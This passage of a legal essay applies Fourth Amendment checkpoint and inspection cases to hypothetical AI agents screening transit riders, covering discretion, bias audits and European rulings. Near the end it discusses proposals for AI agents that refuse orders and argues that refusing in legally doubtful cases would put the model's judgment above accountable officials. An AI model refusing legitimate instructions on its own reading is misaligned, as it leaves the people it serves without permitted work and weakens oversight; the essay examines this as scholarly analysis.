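In *United States v. Aukai* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that once a passenger walks through the metal detector or puts his things on the X-ray belt, he cannot avoid a search by deciding not to fly. Otherwise, an attacker could try one checkpoint after another, leaving whenever he was about to be caught. Daniel Aukai had been sent for closer screening at Honolulu's airport because he had no identification. When a wand sounded over his pocket, he said it was empty, and later that he no longer wanted to fly. Screeners continued the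 search and found drug paraphernalia.

The same decision limits how screeners may search people who can no longer leave. A search must be "no more extensive nor intensive than necessary, in the light of current technology", to find weapons or explosives, and screeners must keep to that purpose in good faith.

The Second Circuit applied similar ideas to public transport in *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006). After the London bombings of July 2005, New York's police began inspecting bags at some subway entrances. Supervisors set how often officers would select a rider, for example every tenth person. Officers looked only into containers that could hold explosives, usually for a few seconds, and could not read papers or record names. A rider could refuse and leave the station, but the police could arrest a rider who then tried to re-enter with the same bag.

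The court accepted that subway riders have a full expectation of privacy in their bags, but it upheld the program because the threat was serious, the inspections were narrow and experts had testified that unpredictable checks deter terrorists. The riders who sued argued that the police ran too few checkpoints to achieve much. The court followed *Sitz* and refused to work out how many the city should run.

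*MacWade* would help the city, and so would part of Stevens's *Sitz* dissent. Stevens supposed that a city could require every subway passenger to walk through a metal detector, provided that the detectors were permanent and everyone had the same search. He objected to surprise and arbitrary choices, which a fixed gate avoids. But he was writing about metal detectors, and *MacWade* involved police searches of bags, so neither gives much support to a gate that asks questions and records the answers.

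### What fits into ten seconds

In *Sitz*, Rehnquist measured objective intrusion by how long a stop lasts and how intense the investigation is. With human officers, length is a fair guide to intensity because an officer can't learn much about a driver in 25 seconds. An automated agent can run extra checks without lengthening the stop, so length is no longer a reliable guide. A rider experiences the same ten seconds whether the agent only scans her for weapons or also analyses her face, voice and past journeys.

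Software also weakens a practical reason for escalating searches in steps. Airport screeners save pat-downs for passengers who set off an alarm, partly because pat-downs take time and annoy people. An agent's extra checks take little time or effort, so the city may be tempted to run all of them on everyone at once, which would eliminate the mild first step. A court applying *Hartwell* should consider what the agent learns about riders it lets through, and whether the agent could have waited for an alert before learning it.

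Riders can use *Aukai*'s reference to current technology to argue that identifying everyone at the gate goes further than necessary if a sensor can detect a gun without identifying the person carrying it. The city could answer that the same words allow it to adopt new sensors as they appear. That is true of better ways to find weapons, but checking faces against a list of unpaid fines has nothing to do with weapons.

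A machine will probably rate low on subjective intrusion. It carries no gun, does not lose its temper and speaks to every rider in the same tone, and people seem to find a robot easier to refuse than a person, at least in the laboratory. But the test measures fear and surprise, and a scan that nobody notices causes neither, so a hidden camera would rate as less intrusive than a courteous officer. Powell assumed that drivers could see the checkpoint and understand what the agents were doing. For riders to be in the same position, a sign at the station would have to list what the machine collects, and the city would have to update the sign whenever it changed the software.

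Riders whom the gate stops stand at a closed barrier with a queue behind them and may not know what went wrong. The drivers at San Clemente complained of stigma, but Powell thought that a public and fairly routine referral would not alarm them. Stevens's remark that "even the most virtuous can be unlucky" is a more realistic view of encounters with the police.

### What scanners found in the New York subway

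New York tried a version of the weapons gate in the summer of 2024. Over about a month, police used Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations, with software meant to distinguish weapons from harmless metal objects. In October the police department reported that 2,749 scans had found 12 knives and no guns. It would not say how many of the knives were illegal. There were 118 false positives, 4.3% of all scans.

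This might be enough under *Sitz*. Twelve knives in 2,749 scans is a hit rate of 0.44%, more than three times the rate at San Clemente, if legal pocketknives count as hits. But city officials had mainly promised to find guns, and the scanners found none. The trial does not show whether the scanners can detect guns in a station, because if one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, a sample of this size would probably not have included one. The trial also did not measure whether the scanners deterred anyone from bringing a gun.

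A manufacturer's own figures are not a safe substitute for a trial either. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of misleading customers about how well its scanners ignore harmless belongings. Evolv agreed to a settlement that bars such unsupported claims.

At the rates in the New York trial, screening one million entries a day would turn up about 4,400 knives and 43,000 false positives. The city's gates might do better with newer software, but riders would also learn to leave at home whatever sets off the alarm.

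### The cost of a million stops

Human officers would need about 350 shifts to handle the city's million daily stops, even if they never paused. Real checkpoints are far less efficient. The Saginaw operation used almost 24 hours of police time to screen 126 vehicles, more than 11 minutes for each. At that rate, a million stops would take over 23,000 shifts.

Rehnquist's deference to the police depends on costs like these. He trusted officials to choose among methods because they have to divide a limited number of officers among many tasks. A police chief who sends 19 officers to a useless checkpoint has 19 fewer on patrol, so the expense gives some assurance that a checkpoint is worthwhile. An automated agent removes that assurance. Once a city has paid for the gates, questioning another thousand riders costs almost nothing, so the city has little reason to stop even if the questions find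 nothing. A court could accept *Sitz* as it stands and still require better evidence for an automated program, because there is less reason to trust the officials' choice.

Officers still have to deal with the alerts. New York's rates imply about 47,000 alerts per million scans, counting both knives and false positives. If each bag check took one minute, a million scans a day would fill about 100 shifts. A city short of officers would therefore want fewer alerts and could raise the alert threshold, but it would have no similar reason to screen fewer people.

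### Whether the number of people matters

The balancing test doesn't clearly account for the size of a program, because *Brown* refers to interference with "individual liberty". In *Mass Seizure and Mass Search*, the law professor Gregory Brazeal calls the wider rule against adding up many people's interests the principle of nonaggregation. The court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance relied on this principle in 2013, when it approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It reasoned that if one person has no Fourth Amendment interest in such records, a large group of people in the same position has none either.

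Brazeal argues that courts nonetheless respond indirectly to frequency, meaning the number of people a practice affects, by changing the rule for each single act. His main example is *Terry v. Ohio*. In the 1950s San Francisco's police chief sent about fifty officers into high-crime areas to stop, question and frisk people who looked suspicious. They made 20,000 stops in the first year, mostly of young black men. Other cities adopted similar tactics, and a presidential commission warned that they were damaging relations with minority groups. The *Terry* opinion quoted that warning. Brennan, who had drafted much of the opinion, wrote to Chief Justice Earl Warren that he feared the police would treat the ruling as a licence for more "aggressive surveillance". The justices required reasonable suspicion for each frisk, which makes mass frisking harder, without ruling that there were too many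 stops.

Brazeal finds the same pattern in *Carpenter*. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that phone companies log the location of 400 million devices, so the government's new tracking power "runs against everyone". The Court then required a warrant for a single person's records.

*Carpenter* is the stronger example because the Court's stated reasoning includes the concern about numbers. For *Terry*, Brazeal relies heavily on a footnote and a private letter, and he acknowledges that police departments later cited the decision as authority for the programs he thinks it was meant to curb. He also notes that the Supreme Court has upheld stops that would be unlawful on their own because the program around them was reasonable, as in *Lidster*, but has never struck down individually lawful acts because there were too many of them.

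An obvious objection to treating mass screening as more intrusive is that a rider loses ten seconds whether the gates stop her alone or a million others as well. Brazeal first answers that people behave differently when they know that everyone is under surveillance, and that the Fourth Amendment protects the security of "the people", which he reads as a collective right. He adds that data about many people can reveal more about each one, for instance when the government knows the contacts of a person's contacts, and that larger collections allow software to make more intrusive predictions. The arguments about data are convincing for gates that keep records, but they hardly apply to a gate that deletes everything when it opens. For such a gate only the argument about security remains, and a loss of security is difficult to measure.

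Adding up everyone's burden would not necessarily help the riders either. A program that stops a million people to find a thousand guns stops as many people per gun as one that stops a thousand people to find one. Expanding a program raises that number when the additional stops find guns less often than the earlier ones did, as they probably would if the city put gates at its most dangerous stations first and then everywhere else.

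Because the system is large, the gates also stop the same person repeatedly. A commuter who enters twice a day on 250 working days would go through 500 stops a year and lose about 83 minutes, whereas a driver in Saginaw County lost 25 seconds on one night. Because one person bears this whole burden, a court can add it up without abandoning the principle of nonaggregation. *Carpenter* depended on how much the records revealed about one man over seven days. The city could reduce the total by questioning each rider only on some trips, as New York's police do when they inspect bags, but its software would then have to choose whom to question each time.

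## Officer discretion and what replaces it in a machine

If the city questions each rider only on some trips, someone or something has to choose the trips. Courts see an officer making that kind of choice on the spot as the main danger of suspicionless screening. In *Brown v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court required either facts about the particular person or a plan that limits officers explicitly and neutrally. A machine that runs the same program on every rider removes the officer's choice, which makes it look like the ideal plan, but other people's choices take its place, along with some that nobody makes deliberately.

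### A stop without a reason

On the evening of November 30, 1976, a patrolman in New Castle County, Delaware, pulled over a car to check the license and registration. He had seen no traffic violation, faulty equipment or suspicious activity, and later explained: "I saw the car in the area and wasn't answering any complaints." As he walked up he smelled marijuana, and then he saw some on the floor. Prosecutors charged William Prouse, the car's registered owner. Neither the police department nor the state had any rules for such checks.

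In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 8–1, that prosecutors could not use marijuana found during a spot check of a driver. Justice Byron White accepted that Delaware had a vital interest in safe roads, on which nearly 48,000 Americans had died in 1977, but he doubted that spot checks served it. Police could check the papers of the many drivers they stopped for violations they had seen. White assumed that officers would find more unlicensed drivers among people who drive badly than among drivers in general, and that anyone willing to drive unlicensed despite the risk of a traffic stop would hardly worry about a spot check.

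White's argument about discretion does not depend on those guesses. The state needed spot checks only because an officer cannot tell by looking which drivers are unsafe, so the officer has no legitimate basis for stopping one apparently safe driver rather than another. He may choose a car out of boredom, on a hunch or because of how the people inside look, and a judge has no way to check his reason afterwards. White called such "standardless and unconstrained discretion" the evil that earlier cases had tried to prevent.

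The decision left Delaware free to use methods that constrain officers, and White suggested questioning all oncoming traffic at a roadblock. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Lewis Powell, assumed that stopping every tenth car would also be acceptable.

Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, accused the majority of turning the adage "misery loves company" into constitutional law, since the police could now impose the same anxiety on every driver but not on a few. He saw no evidence that officers had abused their power, and thought the Equal Protection Clause could deal with discrimination. He added that the state wanted to get unlicensed drivers off the road before they crashed, not to check their papers "as the wreckage is being towed away".

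Rehnquist was right that a roadblock burdens more people than individual stops do, but some of those people have influence and complain, so officials have to defend the roadblock in public. A driver whom a patrolman picks out on a whim has nobody to complain with. At the transit gates, this protection would cover the ten seconds of questioning, which everyone goes through, but it would hardly cover riders held at a closed gate. If the agent holds one rider in a thousand, the other 999 have no reason to object, and they may be glad of the extra security.

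### Roving patrols and fixed checkpoints

Border Patrol agents had claimed much the same freedom as the Delaware patrolman. In *Almeida-Sanchez v. United States* (1973), agents searched a Mexican work-permit holder's car 25 air miles north of the border, without probable cause or consent, and found marijuana. The government relied on a statute that let agents search vehicles within a "reasonable distance" of the border, which a regulation set at 100 miles. The U.S. Supreme Court held that roving patrols could not search cars on that basis.

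The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975) dealt with stops made only to question a car's occupants. One evening in March 1973, bad weather had closed the San Clemente checkpoint, so two officers parked beside the highway and watched passing cars by their headlights. They chased and stopped one car, and later said their only reason was that its three occupants looked Mexican. Two of the three had entered the country illegally.

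Powell, writing for the majority, accepted that illegal immigration was a serious problem and that the intrusion was modest, since such a stop usually took no more than a minute. He objected to the scope of the power the government claimed, which would have let agents stop anyone, day or night, on any road within 100 miles of a 2,000-mile border. San Diego alone had 1.4 million people, and nearly all of its traffic was lawful. The Court therefore required reasonable suspicion that a car contained people who were in the country illegally.

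Apparent ancestry did not meet that standard. Among people of Mexican origin counted in the border states in the 1970 census, the share who had registered as aliens ranged from 8.5% in New Mexico to 20.4% in California. Powell still called Mexican appearance a relevant factor that could count alongside others. The use of apparent ethnicity in immigration stops came before the Court again in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025). Software could apply Powell's distinction precisely. If a scoring model gave appearance or accent a small weight, neither would close a gate by itself, but either could decide a borderline case, always against the same riders.

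Justice William Douglas agreed with the result but disliked the standard. The Court had listed things an officer might consider, such as a heavily loaded car, erratic driving or a road's reputation for smuggling, without explaining which combinations were enough to justify a stop. He predicted that police would cite any item on the list, however little it proved. A scoring model has to give every factor a definite weight, which could resolve Douglas's complaint, but only if someone outside the agency can find out the weights.

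Agents at a fixed checkpoint have more discretion than agents on patrol. In *Martinez-Fuerte* the U.S. Supreme Court let them refer cars to secondary inspection without suspicion, partly because drivers find a checkpoint less frightening than a patrol stop. In *United States v. Ortiz*, however, the Court held searches at inland checkpoints to the same standard as searches on patrol. So judges will tolerate some discretion by agents if the location is fixed and the intrusion that follows is minor.

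### What has satisfied the courts

The programs that courts have upheld share a few features:

- Supervisors choose the place and time. At San Clemente, senior officials decided where the checkpoint stood, so the agents on duty could not move it to suit a hunch.
- Written guidelines tell officers how to carry out the stops. Michigan's state police had guidelines on choosing sites and running the operation before they opened the Saginaw County checkpoint.
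- Officers stop everyone, or every *n*th person, as in the New York subway, where the officer at the table could not skip a rider or add one.

Each of these takes a decision away from the person who will face the driver or rider and gives it to someone who makes it earlier, in general terms, without knowing who will be screened. This lack of knowledge matters more than uniformity, so a lottery would work as well as picking every tenth person. *Prouse* concerned "random" stops, but the patrolman chose whom to stop at his own discretion, not by lot.

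If a city wants to question one rider in ten, a random number generator can pick the riders without any officer, engineer or language model influencing the choice. An agency that instead lets its AI system choose, hoping it will pick better, gives up the simplest way to satisfy *Prouse*.

### Joh's case for taking the officer away

In *Discretionless Policing* (2007), the law professor Elizabeth Joh argued that machines could limit police discretion where judges had not. *Whren* had let police use any traffic violation as an excuse for a stop. In *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001), the Supreme Court also upheld Gail Atwater's arrest for not wearing a seat belt, although the officer had allegedly yelled that they had met before and that she was going to jail. Scandals about police stopping drivers because of their race had led to data collection and official statements, but Joh saw little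 sign that these had changed how police behaved on the road.

Joh's alternative came from a federal plan for "intelligent" highways, in which new cars would carry transponders reporting speed, location and mechanical faults to units along the road. The Federal Communications Commission reserved radio frequencies for the system in 2004. The planners mainly wanted to prevent crashes, but Joh saw that police could use the same signals to mail speeding tickets instead of pulling drivers over. She went through the seven reasons police most often gave for traffic stops, from speeding to drunk driving, and found that the technology could handle all of them except perhaps seat belt violations. Officers stopped nine million drivers for speeding alone in 2002. Under automated enforcement, the two men in *Whren* would have received a ticket and driven on, unless police had grounds to suspect them of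 a drug crime.

Joh considered several objections to her plan. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had studied officers who checked parking meters, one of the most mechanical jobs in policing, and found that even they could be talked out of a ticket by a driver who came back in time. Discretion appears, he wrote, whenever "a person enters the scene". Joh replied that under her plan no person would. Drivers might also want some chance of getting away with a violation, but she did not think that worth protecting. She gave more weight to the worry that people who deal only with machines might come to feel alienated from the law, since research shows that people obey more readily when they think the police have treated them fairly, but she left that question open.

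Joh's argument is convincing for speeding. A speed limit is a number, a sensor can measure the car's speed, and the driver never meets anyone. The transit gates differ on each point. "Evasive" has no numerical threshold, the agent has to interpret what it hears, and the gate physically stops the rider. Joh later became more doubtful about automation in general. In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019), she warned that it would undermine the reason judges defer to the police, which is that officers have a special skill, and asked whether the benefits were worth the loss of policing's social side.

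### Where the discretion goes

At the gates, no officer decides whom to hold, but at least four decisions determine who it will be.

Someone writes the instructions. "Hold riders who refuse to answer" and "hold riders whose answers are evasive" would produce very different queues.

Someone sets the threshold for an alert. Suppose an engineer lowers it so that the agent holds two riders in a thousand instead of one. With a million entries a day, that adds 365,000 stops a year, more than a patrol officer could make in a lifetime.

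Someone also chooses the stations, and using crime figures does not make that choice neutral. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, point out that the area around a railway station looks far more dangerous if analysts divide its crimes by the number of residents rather than by everyone who passes through. Officers also record more crime where they spend more time, so the figures partly reflect past policing.

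Finally, the supplier updates the model. Even if the city keeps its threshold at 0.9, a score of 0.9 from the new version may not mean what it meant before, so the agent could start holding different people without anyone deciding that it should.

Adensamer and Klausner describe the effect of moving caseworkers' discretion into software as a shift from "retail bias" to "wholesale bias". In their example, a caseworker unconsciously prefers people with asymmetrical eyebrows. She sees twelve people a day on 250 days a year, so her bias affects 3,000 people a year, and those who hear about it can try to see a different caseworker. If the same bias is built into software that all 300 caseworkers must use, it affects up to 900,000 people a year, and they cannot avoid it.

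Wholesale bias is easier to find than the bias of a single caseworker, whose 3,000 decisions may be too few to show a pattern and whose reasons are in her head. A system that decides 900,000 cases in the same way leaves plenty of evidence, and a single correction applies everywhere, but this only helps if someone examines the evidence.

The case law does not require anyone to review decisions made above street level, because judges have mostly trusted them. Some scholars think this trust is misplaced. Joh (2012), in *Police Discretion?*, praised Sekhon for showing how much say departments have over whom policing burdens, but she was less hopeful than he was that courts and prosecutors would take up the problem. Friedman and Ponomarenko (2015), in *Democratic Policing*, call police agencies the least regulated part of the executive and note how few statutes govern what they do. The problem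 is greater for the gates, because the engineer who moves the threshold may work for a supplier in another state. She is neither the field officer whom *Brown* was meant to restrain nor the accountable official whom the Court trusted in *Sitz*. A court could close this gap without new doctrine by asking whether a public official approved each of these decisions in writing before it took effect.

### Choices that nobody wrote down

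Even a complete set of written decisions would not fully determine what a language model does. If the instructions tell it to hold evasive riders, it must decide in each exchange what counts as evasive, because nobody has written a definition that covers every answer. In most settings, it also chooses among likely next words partly by chance, so a rider could give the same answer twice and get through only once. Operators can reduce this randomness, but a slight difference in wording can still change the result.

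A 2024 experiment shows how a model's choices about when to call the police can go wrong. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson showed three leading models about 900 videos from home security cameras and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. About 39% of the videos showed a crime, but the models almost always answered that there was none or that they could not tell. They still recommended calling the police for between 20% and 45% of the videos, depending on the model. The skin tone of the people in the videos made little difference, but some of the models recommended calling the police less often in mostly white neighbourhoods. The researchers had not told the models anything about the neighbourhoods, so the models must have reacted to something in the videos that nobody had asked them to consider.

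In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave several models statements in African American English or standard American English and asked them to convict or acquit the speaker of an unspecified crime. The researchers never mentioned the speaker's race, and the statements had nothing to do with any crime. On average the models convicted about 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. When asked to sentence speakers for murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 28% of the speakers of African American English and 23% of the others.

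Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may do better. Neither experiment gave police officers the same test, so the results do not show that a machine would be worse than the people it replaces. But the dialect experiment is uncomfortably close to what the gate would do. One rider might tell it "No, I am not carrying a weapon" and another might say "Nah, I ain't got nothing on me". The gate might treat them differently, even though their answers mean the same thing and the city's instructions would not mention dialect.

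### An audit by repeated and paired cases

An auditor can test for both problems before the gates open. To measure inconsistency, she runs one recorded exchange through the agent 200 times. If the agent holds the rider every time or never, it is at least consistent. If it holds her 60 times, a rider who gives that answer has a 30% chance of missing her train, even though nobody designed the agent to select riders at random.

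To measure bias, the auditor writes pairs of cases that differ in only one respect, such as dialect, accent or name, and compares how often the agent holds each version. This takes many cases when holds are rare. If the agent holds one in a thousand speakers of standard English and two in a thousand speakers of another dialect, the auditor needs about 23,500 simulated riders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Software can run those 47,000 trials affordably in an afternoon. Nobody could run that many with human officers, and an officer who met the same driver 200 times would remember the earlier stops. The ability to test for bias in this way is the best argument for automated screening that the discretion cases offer.

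The method has limits. Invented riders may not resemble real ones, who mumble, travel in groups and answer in the middle of a phone call, so the auditor should also compare her results with the gates' logs. Changing only a name may miss a bias that depends on the station or the time of day. Each new version of the model also needs a new audit, because the old audit tested a version no longer in use.

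A bad audit result would not necessarily win a rider her case either. Under *Whren*, complaints about race fall under the Equal Protection Clause, which generally requires proof that officials intended to discriminate, and possibly no one at the city did. The audit would be more useful under the Fourth Amendment, as evidence that the program lacks the explicit, neutral limits that *Brown* requires, because the city's plan probably does not limit the agent's choices if the city cannot predict whom the agent will hold.

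### The European ruling on passenger records

Europe's highest court has gone further than any American court in deciding how a machine may choose people. Before each flight into or out of the EU, airlines send booking records, including the itinerary, ticket details and who made the booking, to a national office called a Passenger Information Unit. The unit's software compares every passenger, EU citizens included, with watchlists and with profiles of suspicious travel (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*, 2024). By 2020 all but one of the member states had extended the system to flights within the EU. Austria alone collected almost 24 million entries in the system's early stages (Adensamer and Klausner).

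The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive. Belgium's constitutional court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the directive was valid. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld it, but only on a narrow reading.

The directive lets the units compare passengers with "pre-determined" criteria. The judges held that this word rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention and review. They also objected that such systems are opaque, so it may be impossible to find out why the software picked out a particular passenger. She could not then show that the choice was discriminatory, and she would lose her right to an effective remedy in court, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights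 guarantees.

Officials' checks found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. The judges therefore required a person to review every match individually, under objective criteria, before the authorities act against a passenger. The criteria must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as facts against her.

American judges ask how much freedom the officer in the field has. The European judges asked whether anyone could explain the machine's choice to the person it affected, which suits the transit gates better. But their ruling interprets one directive. Read literally, its ban on self-learning systems may not cover a language model that the supplier trains once and then freezes, because the model does not change its criteria while it runs. Yet nobody can list those criteria, so a rider whom the model holds is no better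 able to contest the decision than if the model were still learning. The judges' reasoning about remedies therefore counts against frozen models too. It is the more important half of the ruling, because criteria fixed in advance protect a traveller only if someone knows what they are.

### Tokson's case for keeping people involved

Joh wanted to remove officers because they abuse their discretion. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, fears that automation will leave nobody to refuse an order. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly, a spokeswoman for an opposition party grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked if he wasn't ashamed of himself. He backed down. An appeal to shame would not have worked on an automated system. Automation also lets fewer people control more force, and it removes employees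 who might have reported abuses.

Tokson therefore proposes that judges assessing automated policing consider whether a person controls the encounter and how much civilians helped write the rules. He develops the idea mainly for robots that use force, but it would apply equally to a gate that holds people. Outside the courts, he suggests local civilian boards that could decide which crimes AI systems may police, hear complaints, and approve or reject whole programs. Friedman and Ponomarenko had already argued that the public should debate police policies before they take effect.

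A person at the gate brings back the discretion that *Prouse* condemned. The city could reduce that discretion by letting the attendant open a closed gate but never close an open one, so that only the written program can impose a burden. The attendant could still open the gate mainly for people who look like him, but the city could log every release and audit those as well.

A human check may also become a formality. Adensamer and Klausner write that people readily treat software as more objective than themselves, and that most users understand little of what it does. An attendant who handles hundreds of alerts a day, nearly all of them false, may end up waving everyone through or confirming whatever the screen shows. If a court asked only whether a human was present, the city could pass the test simply by hiring an attendant. The court would also have to ask how often he disagreed with the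 machine, and whether he had the time and information to do so.

*Whren* also raises a legal objection, because the Supreme Court upheld a traffic stop there even though police department rules barred plainclothes officers from making ordinary traffic stops. Judges who would not measure reasonableness by a department's rules may be reluctant to measure it by a civilian board's. But the officers in *Whren* had seen a traffic violation. Where there is no suspicion, the Court already looks closely at the plan, and asking who wrote it is only a small step further.

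Civilian boards may disappoint civil libertarians, too. Some scholars have defended broad police powers by arguing that the minority communities most affected wanted them. A board elected by frightened commuters might well approve the gates, which would make the program more democratic but wouldn't improve its treatment of the riders it holds.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

If machines' obedience is the problem, engineers could build machines that sometimes refuse orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such agents would refuse orders that violate core rules of constitutional or criminal law. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed by them would be much more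 prone to abuse.

Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, which works badly for vague rules such as a ban on "unreasonable" searches. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI systems can now read and reason about legal texts directly, so an agent could look up the relevant law, follow changes in it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They think government especially needs such agents because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages does little to prevent illegal orders.

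An administrator might tell the agent at the transit gates to start holding riders whom detectives want to question about drugs. A law-following agent could recognize that this instruction resembles the Indianapolis checkpoints and refuse it, and every other copy of the agent would do the same. A human officer might also refuse, but she would risk her job, and her colleague on the next shift might comply.

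Having an agent refuse unlawful orders works well for clear violations, but few Fourth Amendment questions are that clear. Federal judges disagreed in 2026 about whether searching license-plate data requires a warrant. An agent that refused in such a case would substitute its own judgment for that of officials who answer to voters, and the discretion that *Prouse* tried to confine would move again, this time to the model's reading of the law. An agent that obeyed in every doubtful case would be little use as a safeguard, because a careful city would give it only orders whose legality was in doubt. The sensible compromise is for the agent to refuse what courts have plainly forbidden and record the rest for a judge or inspector to review.

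The agent may also lack the information to judge whether a screening program is lawful. Lawfulness depends partly on the program's purpose, and an agent at a gate instructed to "look for weapons" cannot detect that detectives read its logs every evening. It would need the whole plan, including any parts the city prefers not to put in writing.

O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and place legal duties on the agents themselves. They admit that this would be a significant change, since the law now gives duties only to people and to bodies that act through people. In 2014, a New York court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person partly because it could not bear legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the law has made similar changes before, as when it invented corporate personhood. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) raises a deeper problem, which is that legislators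 and judges did not write human law with such agents in mind, and that the agents will increasingly help to draft, interpret and enforce it. If police departments used AI systems to write their screening policies, an agent at the gate might check its orders against rules drafted by another copy of the same system.

None of this requires a new right for riders. A court could treat the agent's refusals as part of the plan that limits the program, as it would treat written guidelines for officers. It would then ask who can disable them, because they don't protect riders if the administrator who gives an illegal order can also remove the instruction that makes the agent refuse.

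## Administrative searches: rules and prior review in place of suspicion

Inspection law has long relied on written plans instead of suspicion, and since the 1960s the U.S. Supreme Court has decided what else inspectors need. A city that wants to screen everyone would like to use the same rules.

### The tenant who asked for a warrant

In November 1963 a San Francisco housing inspector came to an apartment building for its yearly check. The manager told him that the ground-floor tenant, Camara, was living in part of his premises. The inspector said the building's permit did not allow this and demanded to inspect the unit. Camara refused because the inspector had no warrant. He refused again two days later, and a third time when two inspectors told him that the housing code required him to let them in. The city charged him with a crime punishable by up to six months in jail.

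In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld a similar conviction, 5–4, reasoning that health and housing inspections touch only the edge of what the Fourth Amendment protects. Justice Byron White rejected that view in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). He thought it strange to protect people fully only when officials suspect them of a crime, and he pointed out that cities enforce housing codes with criminal penalties. He was also concerned that a tenant cannot tell whether the code requires an inspection of his home, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has authority to be there. Camara could find out only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

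The Court therefore gave occupants the right to insist on a warrant, except in emergencies, but it changed what an inspector must show to get one. Inspectors cannot have evidence about each building, because problems such as faulty wiring are invisible from the street and residents may not notice them. White held that a judge may issue the warrant if the home meets "reasonable legislative or administrative standards" for inspecting the area. The standards might depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood. The judge checks that the home meets these standards and does not reconsider the decision to inspect the area.

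White gave three reasons for accepting inspections on these terms. The public had long tolerated them, no other method was likely to work, and they were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime. By contrast, he wrote, the police could not justify searching a whole city in the hope of finding stolen goods. The third reason works against the city with the transit gates, because its agent questions people about themselves and looks for guns.

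### Five officers in a junkyard

Owners in a few trades cannot demand even this kind of warrant. At about noon on November 17, 1982, five officers from New York's Auto Crimes Division entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. State law required anyone who took cars apart for a living to register, record every vehicle and major part, and let police examine the records and stock during business hours. Burger had neither a license nor the records. The officers copied identification numbers from cars and parts in the yard, checked them against a police computer, and found that some were stolen.

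In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), Justice Harry Blackmun upheld the inspection for a 6–3 majority. He reasoned that people who enter a closely regulated business expect inspections and so have less privacy to lose. Officials may inspect such a business without a warrant on three conditions:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade. New York had recorded more than 130,000 stolen cars in 1976, and junkyards were the main market for them.
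- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the scheme. Stolen parts pass through a yard quickly, so officers need surprise.
- The statute must do the work of a warrant through "the certainty and regularity of its application". It has to tell owners that inspections will come and what they will cover, and it has to limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The third condition matters most for screening, and the Court applied it loosely. The division inspected five to ten businesses a day, apparently from a list that detectives had drawn up, and the record did not show why it had picked Burger's yard that day. The majority found the condition met because the law limited inspections to business hours, one trade, and the vehicles and records it covered. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the law did not provide for regular inspections. He also doubted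 that a duty to register and keep records amounted to close regulation, since New York City imposed similar duties on laundries, bowling alleys and coffeehouses. New York's highest court later rejected the closely regulated exception under the state constitution.

Burger had also argued, successfully in the state's highest court, that the law's real purpose was to catch thieves. Blackmun answered that a regulatory scheme may have the same ultimate aim as the criminal law if its immediate goals are narrower, such as making parts traceable, and that police officers may carry out the inspections. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with the later checkpoint cases, in which judges treated stopping cars to control car theft as ordinary crime control. A city that could describe its gates as regulation would avoid much of the purpose test.

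### A chance to object before the penalty

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, to keep the records for 90 days, and to show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel operators sued in 2003.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest records on demand. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, assumed that the searches served a need other than criminal investigation, because they enforced the rule that hotels keep those records. The ordinance was still invalid because, unless there is consent or an emergency, the subject of an administrative search must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty for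 refusing. Under the ordinance, police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months without finding a violation, and the owner would still risk arrest for refusing the next search.

The procedure can be simple. An officer could fill in a subpoena form himself, without probable cause, and an owner who objected could ask an administrative law judge to cancel it. If the officer reasonably feared that the owner would alter the records, he could guard them until the hearing. Sotomayor expected few owners to object.

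The city also argued that hotels are closely regulated, so *Burger*'s looser test should apply. Sotomayor replied that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. She added that the ordinance would fail that test too, partly because it did not restrict which hotels police could search or when. The Court had upheld a law requiring at least four mine inspections a year, but Los Angeles set no comparable standard.

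Soon after the decision, SCOTUSblog predicted that many inspection programs would need re-evaluation. Read literally, Sotomayor's rule would also cover sobriety checkpoints and subway bag searches, where nobody can ask for a hearing first, but courts have not generally read it that way. *Patel* protected the hotels, not the guests whose names the police wanted. A company that screens riders and keeps the records could use the same rule to resist a police demand, but the riders would need a claim of their own, such as the one Okello Chatrie won over his location data.

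### Chalk on a tire

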